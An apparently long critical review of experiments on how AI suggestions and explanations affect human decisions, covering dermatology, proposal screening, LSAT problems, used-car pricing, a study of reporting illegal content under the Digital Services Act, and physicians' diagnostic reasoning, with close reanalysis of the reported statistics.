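Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians from the AI's errors. Xu's explanation, in the Columbia DBMI article, is that experts can check the text against what they already know, whereas for less experienced users the text can become part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures only weakly support it. The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so if the cases with wrong suggestions were as hard as the others, it could not have fallen by more than 11.5 points even if they had copied every error. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician defers to the AI by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

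Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. After adjustment, the share of "deferential" participants, who gave correct answers only when the AI was right, was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

This count does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. If a physician ignores the AI completely on the two or three cases where it is wrong, and has an 11.5% chance of getting each one right, she will miss all of them 70% to 80% of the time. She will then count as deferential if she gets any of the other cases right. Students who know less about skin disease would miss them all even more often. The comparison shows that people with more medical training did better when the AI was wrong, but not how much of this came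 from resisting its explanations.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* provides better evidence that explanations can help specialists. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with and without explanations for the AI's suggestions. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless moles, was 79.9% with the suggestions alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average doesn't show whether they caught more of the AI's errors or accepted more of its correct suggestions.

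### Seeing the AI's answer first

Some of Xu's participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, then reconsidered each case with the AI's output hidden. Xu and colleagues conclude that, for both lay people and physicians, this order makes people more deferential and leads to worse outcomes when the AI is wrong.

The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. By the second round, when everyone had seen the same information, the order made no detectable difference to overall accuracy in either group. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI went first, but this difference was not reliable after adjustment. Among physicians with written explanations, the share was 19 points higher, but the 153 physicians were spread across eight groups of about 19, so the increase amounts to three or four people. Both differences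 are still in the direction expected from anchoring.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

Lane and colleagues tested explanations in a setting where people often disagree about the right answer. MIT Solve, a platform that funds social entrepreneurs, asks screeners to decide which proposals meet its minimum standard. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged 48 proposals submitted to a 2024 challenge on health equity. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and with that recommendation plus a written rationale.

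In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. One group saw only the AI's recommendations and another also saw its rationales, and both made better decisions than people working alone. The rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions more than the recommendations alone did.

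The latest version is less favourable to rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in this version, bare recommendations improved decisions and narrative explanations did not. The versions therefore differ on whether explained recommendations beat working alone, but in each of them the explanations increased compliance without improving quality. In the latest version, rationales also led screeners to reject substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Quality was measured by agreement with that panel, so a screener who disagreed with it for good reasons still counted as wrong.

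In the working paper, when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners followed it 12 points more often if they saw its rationale. The rationale made no detectable difference when GPT-4 cited objective criteria or recommended a pass. Screeners can check a claim about an objective criterion against the application, but they can't look up whether an idea is original enough. The rationales increased compliance only where they were hardest to check, as the persuasion account would predict.

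Rationales may also have made the AI's recommendations easier to check. Screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended failure on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale. But the screeners chose how much to click, so those who clicked more may already have been suspicious and looking for reasons to disagree.

Experts and other screeners responded similarly to the rationales. But Lane and colleagues counted MIT Solve employees, sponsors and reviewers as experts. Their experience may be less useful for checking a rationale than a physician's knowledge of skin disease.

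### Neutral and persuasive wording

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive wording might increase acceptance. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants saw a table of facts about a person or student and predicted either whether the person earned more than a set income or whether the student had passed a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming.

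People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. The evidence for an increase was weaker when the explanation was worded persuasively, and there was no clear increase when the wording was extreme, perhaps because the exaggeration put people off. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups.

In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but this difference was smaller with explanations. This happened even though participants were told after every answer whether they had been right. The explanations did not speed up decisions. People took longest with extremely persuasive text, even though timing started only once the whole explanation had appeared.

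Readers can check very little in these tasks. A student's absences and study time affect how likely she is to pass, but they cannot establish whether she did. An explanation based on them can therefore make the prediction sound more reasonable without helping anyone find out whether it is true.

### Visual puzzles and logic problems

Cohen and colleagues found that explanations had different effects on two kinds of reasoning problem. The first was a visual puzzle in which people choose the missing panel that completes a pattern in a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, with a chance to change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.6 to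 3.8 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

A second study gave five groups of 20 students ten puzzles each. Four of the groups had help from an AI that was right on six of the puzzles. Students without AI solved 24.6%, while the groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no reliable differences between the forms of help. Students with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the model's estimated probability for each option, but the differences in error correction across the four AI groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). According to the SmarterArticles blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Cohen and colleagues first called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox", then changed the title and removed the word "persuasion" in August.

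The results for logic problems were very different. Another 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six of them correctly.

| Help with the logic problems | Right suggestions accepted | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
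| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They also did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. Persuasion can't explain this, because it would have made them accept more of the wrong answers. The explanations probably helped because they and the arguments are both in words, so a reader can check the explanation's steps against the text. In the visual puzzles, the reader must first translate a sentence about shapes and rows back into the image.

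This is good evidence that explanations can help people catch errors, but it rests on few cases. All the errors came from four questions, and each group had 20 students. The difference between 27.5% and 47.5% is 16 corrected answers out of 80, and a few unusually revealing explanations could have produced much of it. Students also saw different models on the two tasks, and ChatGPT-5's explanations may simply have been better than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes had trouble counting the shapes. In the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations did not improve results on questions from the same test. Cohen and colleagues reused that experiment's expert explanations, which helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. Even when people can check the answers to a task, an explanation may not help them catch errors if it doesn't help them check.

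### Used-car prices

The experiment on used-car prices by Mishra and colleagues falls between these results. Averaged over both of their displays, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision (the ratio of right decisions to wrong ones) by about 16%. The share of correct decisions rose by about three percentage points.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right. Explanations raised acceptance of correct verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong verdicts fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. The explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's verdict, and because the AI was right on three-quarters of the cars, people made better decisions on average.

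At the measured rates, explanations would improve average accuracy if the AI was right more than a third of the time. That threshold is very uncertain. At the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval, explanations would lower the rejection of wrong verdicts by more than eight points, and would improve average accuracy only if the AI was right at least about 64% of the time.

### Expertise, difficulty and checkability

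Three of these experiments allow a direct comparison of the same kind of suggestions with and without explanations. The figures are percentage-point differences in the share of correct decisions.

| Task | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, lay people | +4.8 | −6.5 | +2.9 |
| Used-car prices | +4.7 | −2.3 (not reliable) | +2.9 |
| Logic problems | +26.7 | +20.0 | +24.0 |

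The overall gains are the same for skin photographs and used cars, but the harm when the AI was wrong may differ. When the AI was wrong, explanations helped people only in the logic problems.

How easily people can check an explanation best accounts for this split. LSAT questions contain everything needed to test an explanation, but a lay person looking at a mole can't tell how much asymmetry is normal, and facts about a student don't settle whether she passed. The MIT Solve results also support this account, and they come from a single experiment with the same screeners and the same AI. However, Lane and colleagues did not design the two kinds of criterion to differ only in how easily people could check them.

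Expertise probably matters because it lets people check things that others can't. A dermatologist knows which harmless moles look irregular, so she can test an explanation that cites an irregular border. If so, expertise should protect people less when even experts can't establish the right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The practitioners chose that option 86% of the time. Neither option was wrong, so this was not over-reliance in the usual sense. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of explanation, because no group saw the agent's preference without its arguments. But it shows that experts can follow an AI most of the time when they have no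 right answer to check it against.

A task's difficulty is a poorer guide to whether explanations will help. People found both the visual puzzles and the logic problems hard, but explanations clearly improved accuracy only on the logic problems. An explanation is more valuable on a hard task only if it helps people check the AI's answer. Difficulty also affects what an experiment can detect, because people who are nearly always wrong without AI, like the physicians in Xu's experiment, can't become much less accurate with it.

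The user of the reporting form is more like the lay people judging moles than the students solving logic problems. She can check every quotation in the rationale, but without some knowledge of German criminal law she can't tell whether it supports the right provision.

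## An experiment on reporting illegal content with AI help

Sekwenz and colleagues put 450 people in this user's position and scored the provisions they chose and the reasons they wrote. One group of 150 worked unaided, another 150 saw a suggestion with an explanation, and the other 150 used evaluative AI, which recommended no provision. When the AI was wrong, many more people chose the right provision with evaluative AI than with an explained suggestion. The written reasons were about equally good in all three groups, although the paper's abstract suggests otherwise.

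### The reporting duty

Under the Digital Services Act, illegal content is any information that breaks EU law, or a member state's law that complies with EU law. Article 16 requires hosting services, including social networks, to make it easy for people to report such content and to submit a "sufficiently substantiated explanation" of why it is illegal, its exact location, their name and email address, and a statement of good faith (Council of the EU, 2022).

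The explanation can have legal consequences. A hosting service is not liable for what its users post if it doesn't know that the content is illegal, or if it acts quickly once it knows. A report gives the service that knowledge if it would let a diligent provider recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Clear reasons therefore matter most for posts that are not obviously illegal.

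Sekwenz and colleagues modelled their form on Facebook's reporting form for Germany, where users had to choose from 22 provisions of criminal law or "Something else". Article 16 does not require users to name a provision of criminal law.

Facebook's reporting form is about to change. The European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It has since made a set of promises by Meta, which owns both platforms, legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will pick from common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods, and will not have to give a legal explanation. Meta has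 four months to comply. Facebook users will therefore soon face an easier task than the experiment's participants did, though they will still have to choose a category.

### What participants did

The participants lived in Germany, spoke fluent English and signed up through Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. Each looked through a feed of 12 invented posts, ten harmless and two illegal. To report a post, they chose a legal provision, marked which elements of the offence were present and cited evidence from the post. They also chose what action the platform should take and judged whether it would be proportionate. They earned £1.60, plus up to £2.00 for choosing the right provisions and explaining them well.

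The illegal posts came from four cases based on German court decisions. In one case the user displayed a prohibited symbol (section 86a), in another he called on others to burn down offices (section 111), and in a third he wrote that foreigners should be driven out (section 130). In the fourth case the user sold medicines without a licence, and the right choice was "Something else". Each participant saw two versions of the same case.

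In the two groups with AI, the help was right for one of these posts and wrong for the other. People with an explained suggestion saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. People with evaluative AI could look through arguments for and against the candidate provisions, with none highlighted. When the evaluative AI was wrong, it gave stronger arguments for the same wrong provision that was highlighted for the other group.

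No group saw a highlighted provision without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made wrong suggestions more or less harmful. Any difference between the two groups might come mostly from the highlighting.

### Three kinds of wrong suggestion

Sekwenz and colleagues randomly assigned each participant who had AI help to one of three kinds of error. The examples are for a post that belongs under section 130, which covers hate speech.

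| Kind of error | What the AI favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | A closely related but wrong provision | Section 111, public incitement to crime |
| Overbreadth | A related provision that is too broad | Section 166, defamation of religions |
| Out-of-scope | A legally irrelevant provision | Section 269, forgery of data |

A near-miss suggestion is plausible enough to mislead a careful reader. An overbroad suggestion might lead to too many posts being removed, and an out-of-scope one might send the report to the wrong place.

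The labels fit some cases better than others. For the posts selling medicines, the possible near-misses included incitement to crime and forgery of data, neither of which sounds much like selling medicines. Section 111 counts as a near-miss when the right answer is section 130, but in the reverse case section 130 counts as overbroad. The three labels therefore reflect the researchers' legal judgement in each case, not a fixed scale of how similar two provisions look to a lay reader.

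The correct answers also depend on legal judgement. The researchers used ChatGPT to turn the court cases into scenarios, and two of them, who knew German law and had worked in fields close to law for more than four years, checked the results. They rated the incitement and hate speech cases as hard. A lawyer might think that a post urging readers to drive people out falls under both section 130 and section 111, but the scoring accepts only one answer. Some of the near-misses that people accepted may therefore have been defensible.

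### Right and wrong choices

The table gives the share of people who chose the right provision.

| | Explained suggestion | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

With the explained suggestion, accuracy was 41 points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right, compared with only 8 points lower with evaluative AI. The 28-point difference between the groups when the AI was wrong is statistically reliable, and it hardly changed when Sekwenz and colleagues adjusted for participants' legal knowledge, AI literacy, trust in automation and enjoyment of thinking.

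It is less clear how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because Sekwenz and colleagues don't report the unaided group's accuracy and only compare accuracy between the two groups with AI. If unaided people chose correctly for 70% of the posts, wrong suggestions with explanations lowered accuracy by 24 points and right ones raised it by 17. If unaided people chose correctly for only 46%, the wrong suggestions did no harm and the right ones added 41 points. Jain and colleagues count reliance as excessive only when people do worse than they would alone, so the experiment can't establish over-reliance under their definition.

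The 46.0% also doesn't measure how many people accepted the wrong suggestion. The other 54% chose a wrong provision, but some of them may have rejected the highlighted one and picked another wrong one. Nobody answered before seeing the AI's help, so there is no way to tell who changed their mind.

The two posts were also versions of the same case. Someone who had just reported a hateful post under section 130, with the AI's support, had reason to be suspicious when the AI suggested section 111 for a very similar post. Half the participants were meant to see the right suggestion first and half the wrong one, which kept the comparison between the groups fair. But participants in both groups may have been more accurate on wrong suggestions than a user who reports a single post and has nothing to compare it with.

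The evaluative AI's arguments may have helped users in a way that a real system's would not. Sekwenz and colleagues wrote full arguments for some provisions but often only weak, minimal or placeholder ones for others. If the right provision was usually among those with full arguments, users could ignore most of the list before thinking about the law. But the researchers also deliberately played down the alternatives to the wrong provision, which would have made the right one harder to find. It isn't clear which effect was larger. A real evaluative system would need convincing arguments for every plausible provision, which would give users more to read and more ways to go wrong.

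### The odds ratio of 10.96

Sekwenz and colleagues report that evaluative AI multiplied the odds of choosing the right provision by 10.96 when the AI was wrong. That looks far too large for an increase from 46% to 74%. From the overall rates, the odds (right choices divided by wrong ones) and their ratio are:

- evaluative AI: 74 ÷ 26 = 2.85
- explained suggestion: 46 ÷ 54 = 0.85
- odds ratio: 2.85 ÷ 0.85 = 3.3

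The larger figure applies only to near-misses. The statistical model allows the benefit of evaluative AI to differ between the three kinds of error:

log odds of a right choice = constant + *b* × evaluative AI + error kind + (evaluative AI × error kind) + legal case

Near-misses are the model's baseline, so both terms that contain the error kind are zero for them. The coefficient *b* therefore measures the benefit of evaluative AI for near-misses alone, and exponentiating it gives an odds ratio of 10.96. Multiplying this ratio by the estimated correction for each other kind of error, 0.40 for overbreadth and 0.07 for out-of-scope errors, gives odds ratios of 4.4 and 0.8.

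These odds ratios, the overall rates and the number of people who encountered each kind of error are enough to estimate the share of correct choices for each kind.

| Kind of error | Explained suggestion | Evaluative AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | about 23% | about 76% | 10.96 |
| Overbreadth | about 44% | about 78% | 4.4 |
| Out-of-scope | about 75% | about 70% | 0.8 |
| All errors | 46% | 74% | 3.3 |

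The percentages for the separate kinds are approximate because the estimate leaves out differences between the four legal cases. They imply 112 right choices with evaluative AI, close to the actual number of 111.

The overall odds ratio of 3.3 is much lower than the 10.96 for near-misses because it includes the out-of-scope errors, on which the two groups did about equally well. For near-misses, the share of right choices was a little more than three times as high, not 11 times as the odds ratio might suggest. The near-miss odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.35 to 27.65, because only 52 people in each group saw a near-miss.

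Sekwenz and colleagues' model gives no sign that evaluative AI helped with out-of-scope errors, although they write that it had an advantage with all three kinds of error. The odds ratio for out-of-scope errors is slightly below 1, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that evaluative AI did harm.

Among people who saw an explained suggestion, near-misses led to the most wrong choices. About a quarter of those who saw a near-miss chose the right provision, compared with three-quarters of those who saw an out-of-scope suggestion. This fits the earlier finding that people catch large errors more easily than small ones. A user can doubt that a hateful post is a forgery of data without knowing any law, but needs to know how the offences in sections 111 and 130 differ to reject the first in favour of the second.

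People using evaluative AI did about as well when the suggestion was a near-miss as when it was overbroad, perhaps because they could read the arguments for section 130 alongside those for section 111.

### Distance from the right provision

Sekwenz and colleagues scored how far each choice was from the right provision. On this scale of misclassification distance, the right provision scored 0, a near-miss 1, a related but wrong provision 2 and an out-of-scope provision 3. When the AI was wrong, choices were reliably closer to the right provision with evaluative AI, but this benefit again disappeared for out-of-scope errors.

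The researchers conclude that evaluative AI kept people closer to the right provision even when they did not find it. However, their tests include people who chose correctly, whose distance is 0, so the average distance falls when more people are right, even if the wrong choices are no closer.

One of the reported tests can help separate the two. It compares each of the 150 people who had evaluative AI with each of the 150 who had an explained suggestion, which makes 22,500 pairs, and counts how often the person with evaluative AI was further from the right answer. Ties count as half. The count was 8,128. It would have been 8,100 if evaluative AI had only made more people choose correctly and the wrong choices had been equally far from the right answer in both groups. Nearly all the improvement in distance therefore comes from more people choosing correctly.

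This calculation is slightly unfair to evaluative AI because most wrong choices in the other group probably came after a near-miss, and anyone who copied a near-miss scored only 1. But the published tests don't show that evaluative AI made people's remaining errors less serious.

### How accurate the AI would have to be

When the AI was right, people were correct 4.7 points more often with the explained suggestion than with evaluative AI, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Sekwenz and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the two forms of help as equivalent if they could rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction. They could not rule out an advantage of more than five points for the explained suggestion.

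Taking the estimates at face value, the better form of help depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of right suggestions, the explained suggestion gains *p* × 4.7 points and loses (1 − *p*) × 28 points relative to evaluative AI. The two are equal when

*p* = 28 ÷ (28 + 4.7) = 0.86

| AI is right | Accuracy with explained suggestion | Accuracy with evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 66.3% | 78.0% |
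| 80% | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| 86% | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| 95% | 84.6% | 81.6% |

The first row matches the experiment, where half the suggestions were wrong. The explained suggestion gives higher accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

That threshold is uncertain because the 4.7-point advantage is an imprecise estimate, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −3.5 to 12.9 points. If the advantage were 12.9 points, the explained suggestion would be better once the AI was right 68% of the time. If it had no advantage when the AI was right, it would never be better.

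The threshold also depends on which errors the AI makes. Based on the approximate rates for each kind, it would be about 92% if every error were a near-miss and 88% if every error were overbroad. If every error were out of scope, the explained suggestion would be at least as good at any level of accuracy. As AI systems improve, they will probably stop making absurd suggestions before they stop making plausible ones. Each remaining error could then do more damage, which would offset part of the benefit of making fewer errors.

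Sekwenz and colleagues suggest using evaluative AI selectively, for example when the model's confidence is low or the user disagrees with it. This would save time on easy posts, but it would prevent near-misses only if the model was unsure when it made them or the user had formed her own view first.

### Removal and routing

Sekwenz and colleagues also examined what people wanted done about the posts they reported. When the AI made an overbroad suggestion, 81.5% of people who saw the suggestion with an explanation and 91.7% of those with evaluative AI asked for a severe measure, such as removing the post or suspending the account. The difference was not reliable. The researchers call these requests "over-removal", but all the posts were illegal, so removing them may have been reasonable.

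When the AI made an out-of-scope suggestion, 95.5% of people with the explained suggestion and everyone with evaluative AI failed to mark the report as out of scope. Sekwenz and colleagues count this as misrouting, though they attribute the lack of variation to the measure or the interface. The measure also counts it as misrouting when a person ignored the AI's suggestion and correctly reported a hateful post under section 130. We can therefore learn little about either form of help from these figures.

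### Time

When the AI was right, the median time was 204 seconds with the explained suggestion and 236 seconds with evaluative AI. Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that the explained suggestion makes decisions faster, but the evidence is borderline. In their main model, people took about 14% longer with evaluative AI (p = .064), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% shorter to 31% longer. A second test, which compared the ranks of the times, gave p = .0498, but it was one-tailed, so it tested only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .10.

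The speed comparison is between two forms of AI help. Sekwenz and colleagues did not test whether the explained suggestion saved time over working alone, though a reader could easily conclude that it did, because the abstract mentions the faster decisions in the same sentence as a comparison with unaided reporting. They also give no times for wrong suggestions, so we can't tell whether people slowed down when something looked wrong, as the eye doctors and sleep technologists did.

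If evaluative AI adds 32 seconds per report whether the AI is right or wrong, the extra time needed to gain one more right choice depends on how often the AI is wrong. With an AI that is right half the time, users make one more right choice for about every nine reports, which takes less than five extra minutes. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, gaining one takes about 54 reports and almost half an hour of extra time. If the AI is right more than 86% of the time, users would spend longer with evaluative AI and be right less often.

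These results are consistent with the trade-off described earlier, in which people who check less save time and miss more errors. But they are weak evidence for it, because the time difference comes from posts where the AI was right and the accuracy difference from posts where it was wrong. The recorded times of three to four minutes probably also include filling in the rest of the form, so some of the time difference may be unrelated to choosing a provision.

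### Written reasons

According to the abstract, suggestions with explanations do not improve the quality of people's reasons compared with unaided reporting, and "can degrade" it. The results do not support the claim that quality can fall.

Two trained raters graded the reasons from 1 to 5 on four scales, and Sekwenz and colleagues averaged the raters' scores. An appendix table gives the differences between the unaided group and the group with explained suggestions. A negative number means unaided people wrote worse reasons.

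| Scale | Unaided minus explained suggestion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the legal elements | −0.13 | −0.36 to 0.09 |
| Proportionality | −0.05 | −0.30 to 0.20 |
| Depth of reasoning | −0.10 | −0.33 to 0.13 |
| Overall quality | −0.15 | −0.39 to 0.09 |

All four differences slightly favour the explained suggestion, and none is reliable. The largest harm from explained suggestions that is compatible with the data, given by the upper end of each interval, is 0.09 points for coverage and overall quality, 0.13 for depth and 0.20 for proportionality. A drop of 0.20 is small, equivalent to one of the two raters marking 40% of the reports one point lower. The intervals allow for larger benefits than harms, up to 0.39 points for overall quality.

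Sekwenz and colleagues are more careful in the rest of the paper than in the abstract. In the results, they report no reliable differences between the three groups on any scale, and they conclude that evaluative AI did not reliably improve people's reasons either. Evaluative AI and the explained suggestion differed by no more than 0.07 points on any scale, even though the two groups were 28 points apart in accuracy when the AI was wrong. In the appendix, the table of pairwise comparisons puts evaluative AI 0.06 points above unaided work on overall quality, but the other figures imply a difference of 0.14. Neither difference would be reliable.

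These averages combine posts where the AI was right with posts where it was wrong, so explained suggestions could have improved the reasons in one case and worsened them in the other. To check, Sekwenz and colleagues compared each person's reasons for the two posts. They found no reliable decline on any scale when the AI was wrong, and no sign that one kind of error affected reasons more than another. They don't estimate the size of the differences, so it is hard to judge how much of a decline they might have missed.

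They did not directly compare reasons written after a wrong suggestion with those of unaided people, which would be the best test of whether bad AI help worsens reasoning. Across both posts, people with explained suggestions scored 0.15 points higher on overall quality than unaided people. If each person contributed one report after a right suggestion and one after a wrong one, reasons written after wrong suggestions would be worse than unaided ones only if they scored more than 0.30 points below those written after right suggestions. For proportionality, a gap of 0.10 would be enough. An experiment like this one could easily miss gaps of that size.

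The form may have hidden some effects. It asked everyone to address the elements of the offence and cite evidence, and participants knew that good reasons could earn them a bonus. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that the form's fields raised the quality of reasons in every group, which left less room for the groups to differ. With an empty text box and no bonus, people who had accepted a highlighted provision might have written much less. They might also have copied the AI's rationale, which would have made their reasons look better without any more thought.

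The researchers' other explanation is that evaluative AI helps people choose a better provision but doesn't help them put an argument into words. The raters may also have given good marks to people who argued well for the wrong provision. The raters' instructions include a sample comment about a participant who confused section 111 with section 130 but gave detailed reasoning.

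## The quality of the reasons people write

The "quality" of a written justification can refer to several properties, so a rater who gives good marks to a detailed argument for the wrong provision has not necessarily made a mistake. AI help may improve one of these properties while worsening another.

### Four meanings of quality

Suppose the user of the reporting form has picked a provision and typed three sentences in support of it. Someone judging her reasoning could ask four things:

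1. Is the text clear and complete? It should cover the elements of the offence and point to the relevant words in the post.
2. Is it true? The post should contain those words, and the provision should cover them.
3. Are the reasons her own? She may have worked them out herself or taken them from the AI's rationale.
4. Did the reasons lead her to the provision, or did she look for them after choosing it?

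How clearly a text is written doesn't determine whether it is true. Who wrote the reasons is also a separate question from whether they led to the choice, and these two are easier to confuse. If the user reads the AI's rationale, finds it convincing, picks section 111 because of it and pastes the rationale into the text box, the reasons are not her own work, but they did lead to her choice. If she clicks the highlighted provision out of habit and then writes a new argument for it, the argument is her own but played no part in the choice.

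### The basing relation

When a person holds a belief for a particular reason, philosophers call the link between the two the epistemic basing relation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic Basing Relation*). Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, gives the example of two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in a course and believe they will get an A. They have the same evidence, but Anna believes it because of her results, while Barry believes it because he hopes so.

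Two users of the reporting form could differ in the same way and still submit identical reports. Both might choose section 130 and quote the sentence that vilifies a religious minority, but one chose the provision because of that sentence and the other because the form highlighted the provision.

On most causal theories, a reason can become the basis of a belief after the belief has formed, by keeping it in place. A user might pick section 130 on a hunch, read the post closely while writing her report, and from then on hold her view because of what she read. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes an account that suggests a way to test this. On that account, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to give up or revise the belief on losing the reason. If the user learned that she had misread the quoted sentence and still kept section 130 without reconsidering, her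 choice probably did not rest on that sentence.

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can be based on a reason that the person accepts but that has no effect on the belief. In a case devised by Keith Lehrer, a superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it and sees that the argument is sound, but the crime is so grisly that he couldn't believe the conclusion without his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, because the belief comes solely from the cards. On a "doxastic" theory, a belief is based on a reason if the person believes the reason is a good one. A user who trusts the highlight as the lawyer trusts his cards, and then finds a sound legal argument, would have a well-based choice on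 that theory but not on a simple causal one.

The user's real reason may also be a good one that she has no room to state on the form. *Epistemic Reasons II* separates the reasons why someone has a belief from the reasons that are her own. A brain lesion can explain a belief without being the believer's reason for it. A highlight could likewise draw the user to section 111 without her noticing. But if she thinks "this system is nearly always right", the suggestion is a reason of her own, and with the 99% adviser it is a strong one. It isn't a legal explanation, though, so she has to write something else.

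This matters little to a moderator who only needs a sound legal argument, but it matters more when an organisation has people review AI suggestions as an independent check. If reviewers accept a suggestion first and then write a defence of it, their written reasons are not evidence that they checked it.

### What raters can see

Raters normally have only the text. Consider two reports that both wrongly choose section 111.

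| | The user's own careful argument | The AI's rationale, copied |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and complete | Yes | Probably |
| True | Accurate quotations, wrong conclusion | Accurate quotations, wrong conclusion |
| Her own | Yes | No |
| Led to the choice | Unknown | Unknown |

A rater with a rubric for coverage and depth could give both reports high marks. The rater would catch the wrong conclusion only if they knew the right answer and had been told to mark down wrong conclusions. They would need the AI's rationale to spot the copying. No rater can tell from the finished text alone whether the reasons led to the choice, because that depends on what the user would have done without them.

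"The form suggested section 111 and it is usually right" would score very low on the same rubric, even though it may be the most accurate account of her decision.

### Scores for physicians' reasoning

Much of the experimental evidence on AI and written reasoning comes from medicine, where researchers have built detailed rubrics. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 American physicians to work through up to six cases in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

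Each plausible diagnosis earned one point, with up to two more for the findings that supported it and up to two for the findings against it. The final diagnosis earned up to two points. With three plausible diagnoses, that makes five points for diagnoses and 12 for evidence, plus the points for next steps. Wrong diagnoses earned nothing, but raters did not penalise sound reasoning built on them, so a physician could put the wrong diagnosis first, argue well for it and keep most of the points.

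The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of two points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also detected no difference in final diagnoses or time spent. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, so the physicians missed much of the help it could have given them. The study took place in late 2023, and more than half of the physicians had never used such tools or used them less than once a month.

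A later trial in Pakistan had a very different result. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians who had all been trained to use language models. Raters used a similar rubric. Physicians who could consult a model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points. The two groups spent about the same time on each case.

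Cusacovich and colleagues suggest that benefits may be larger when physicians get AI training along with the tool. This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because both groups had the training. The physicians without AI also scored much lower than their American counterparts, which left more room for AI to help. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they could have raised their scores by copying more from it, because the score measures the written answer regardless of who thought of it.

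In both of those trials, the researchers did not alter the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate AI output critically.

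| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

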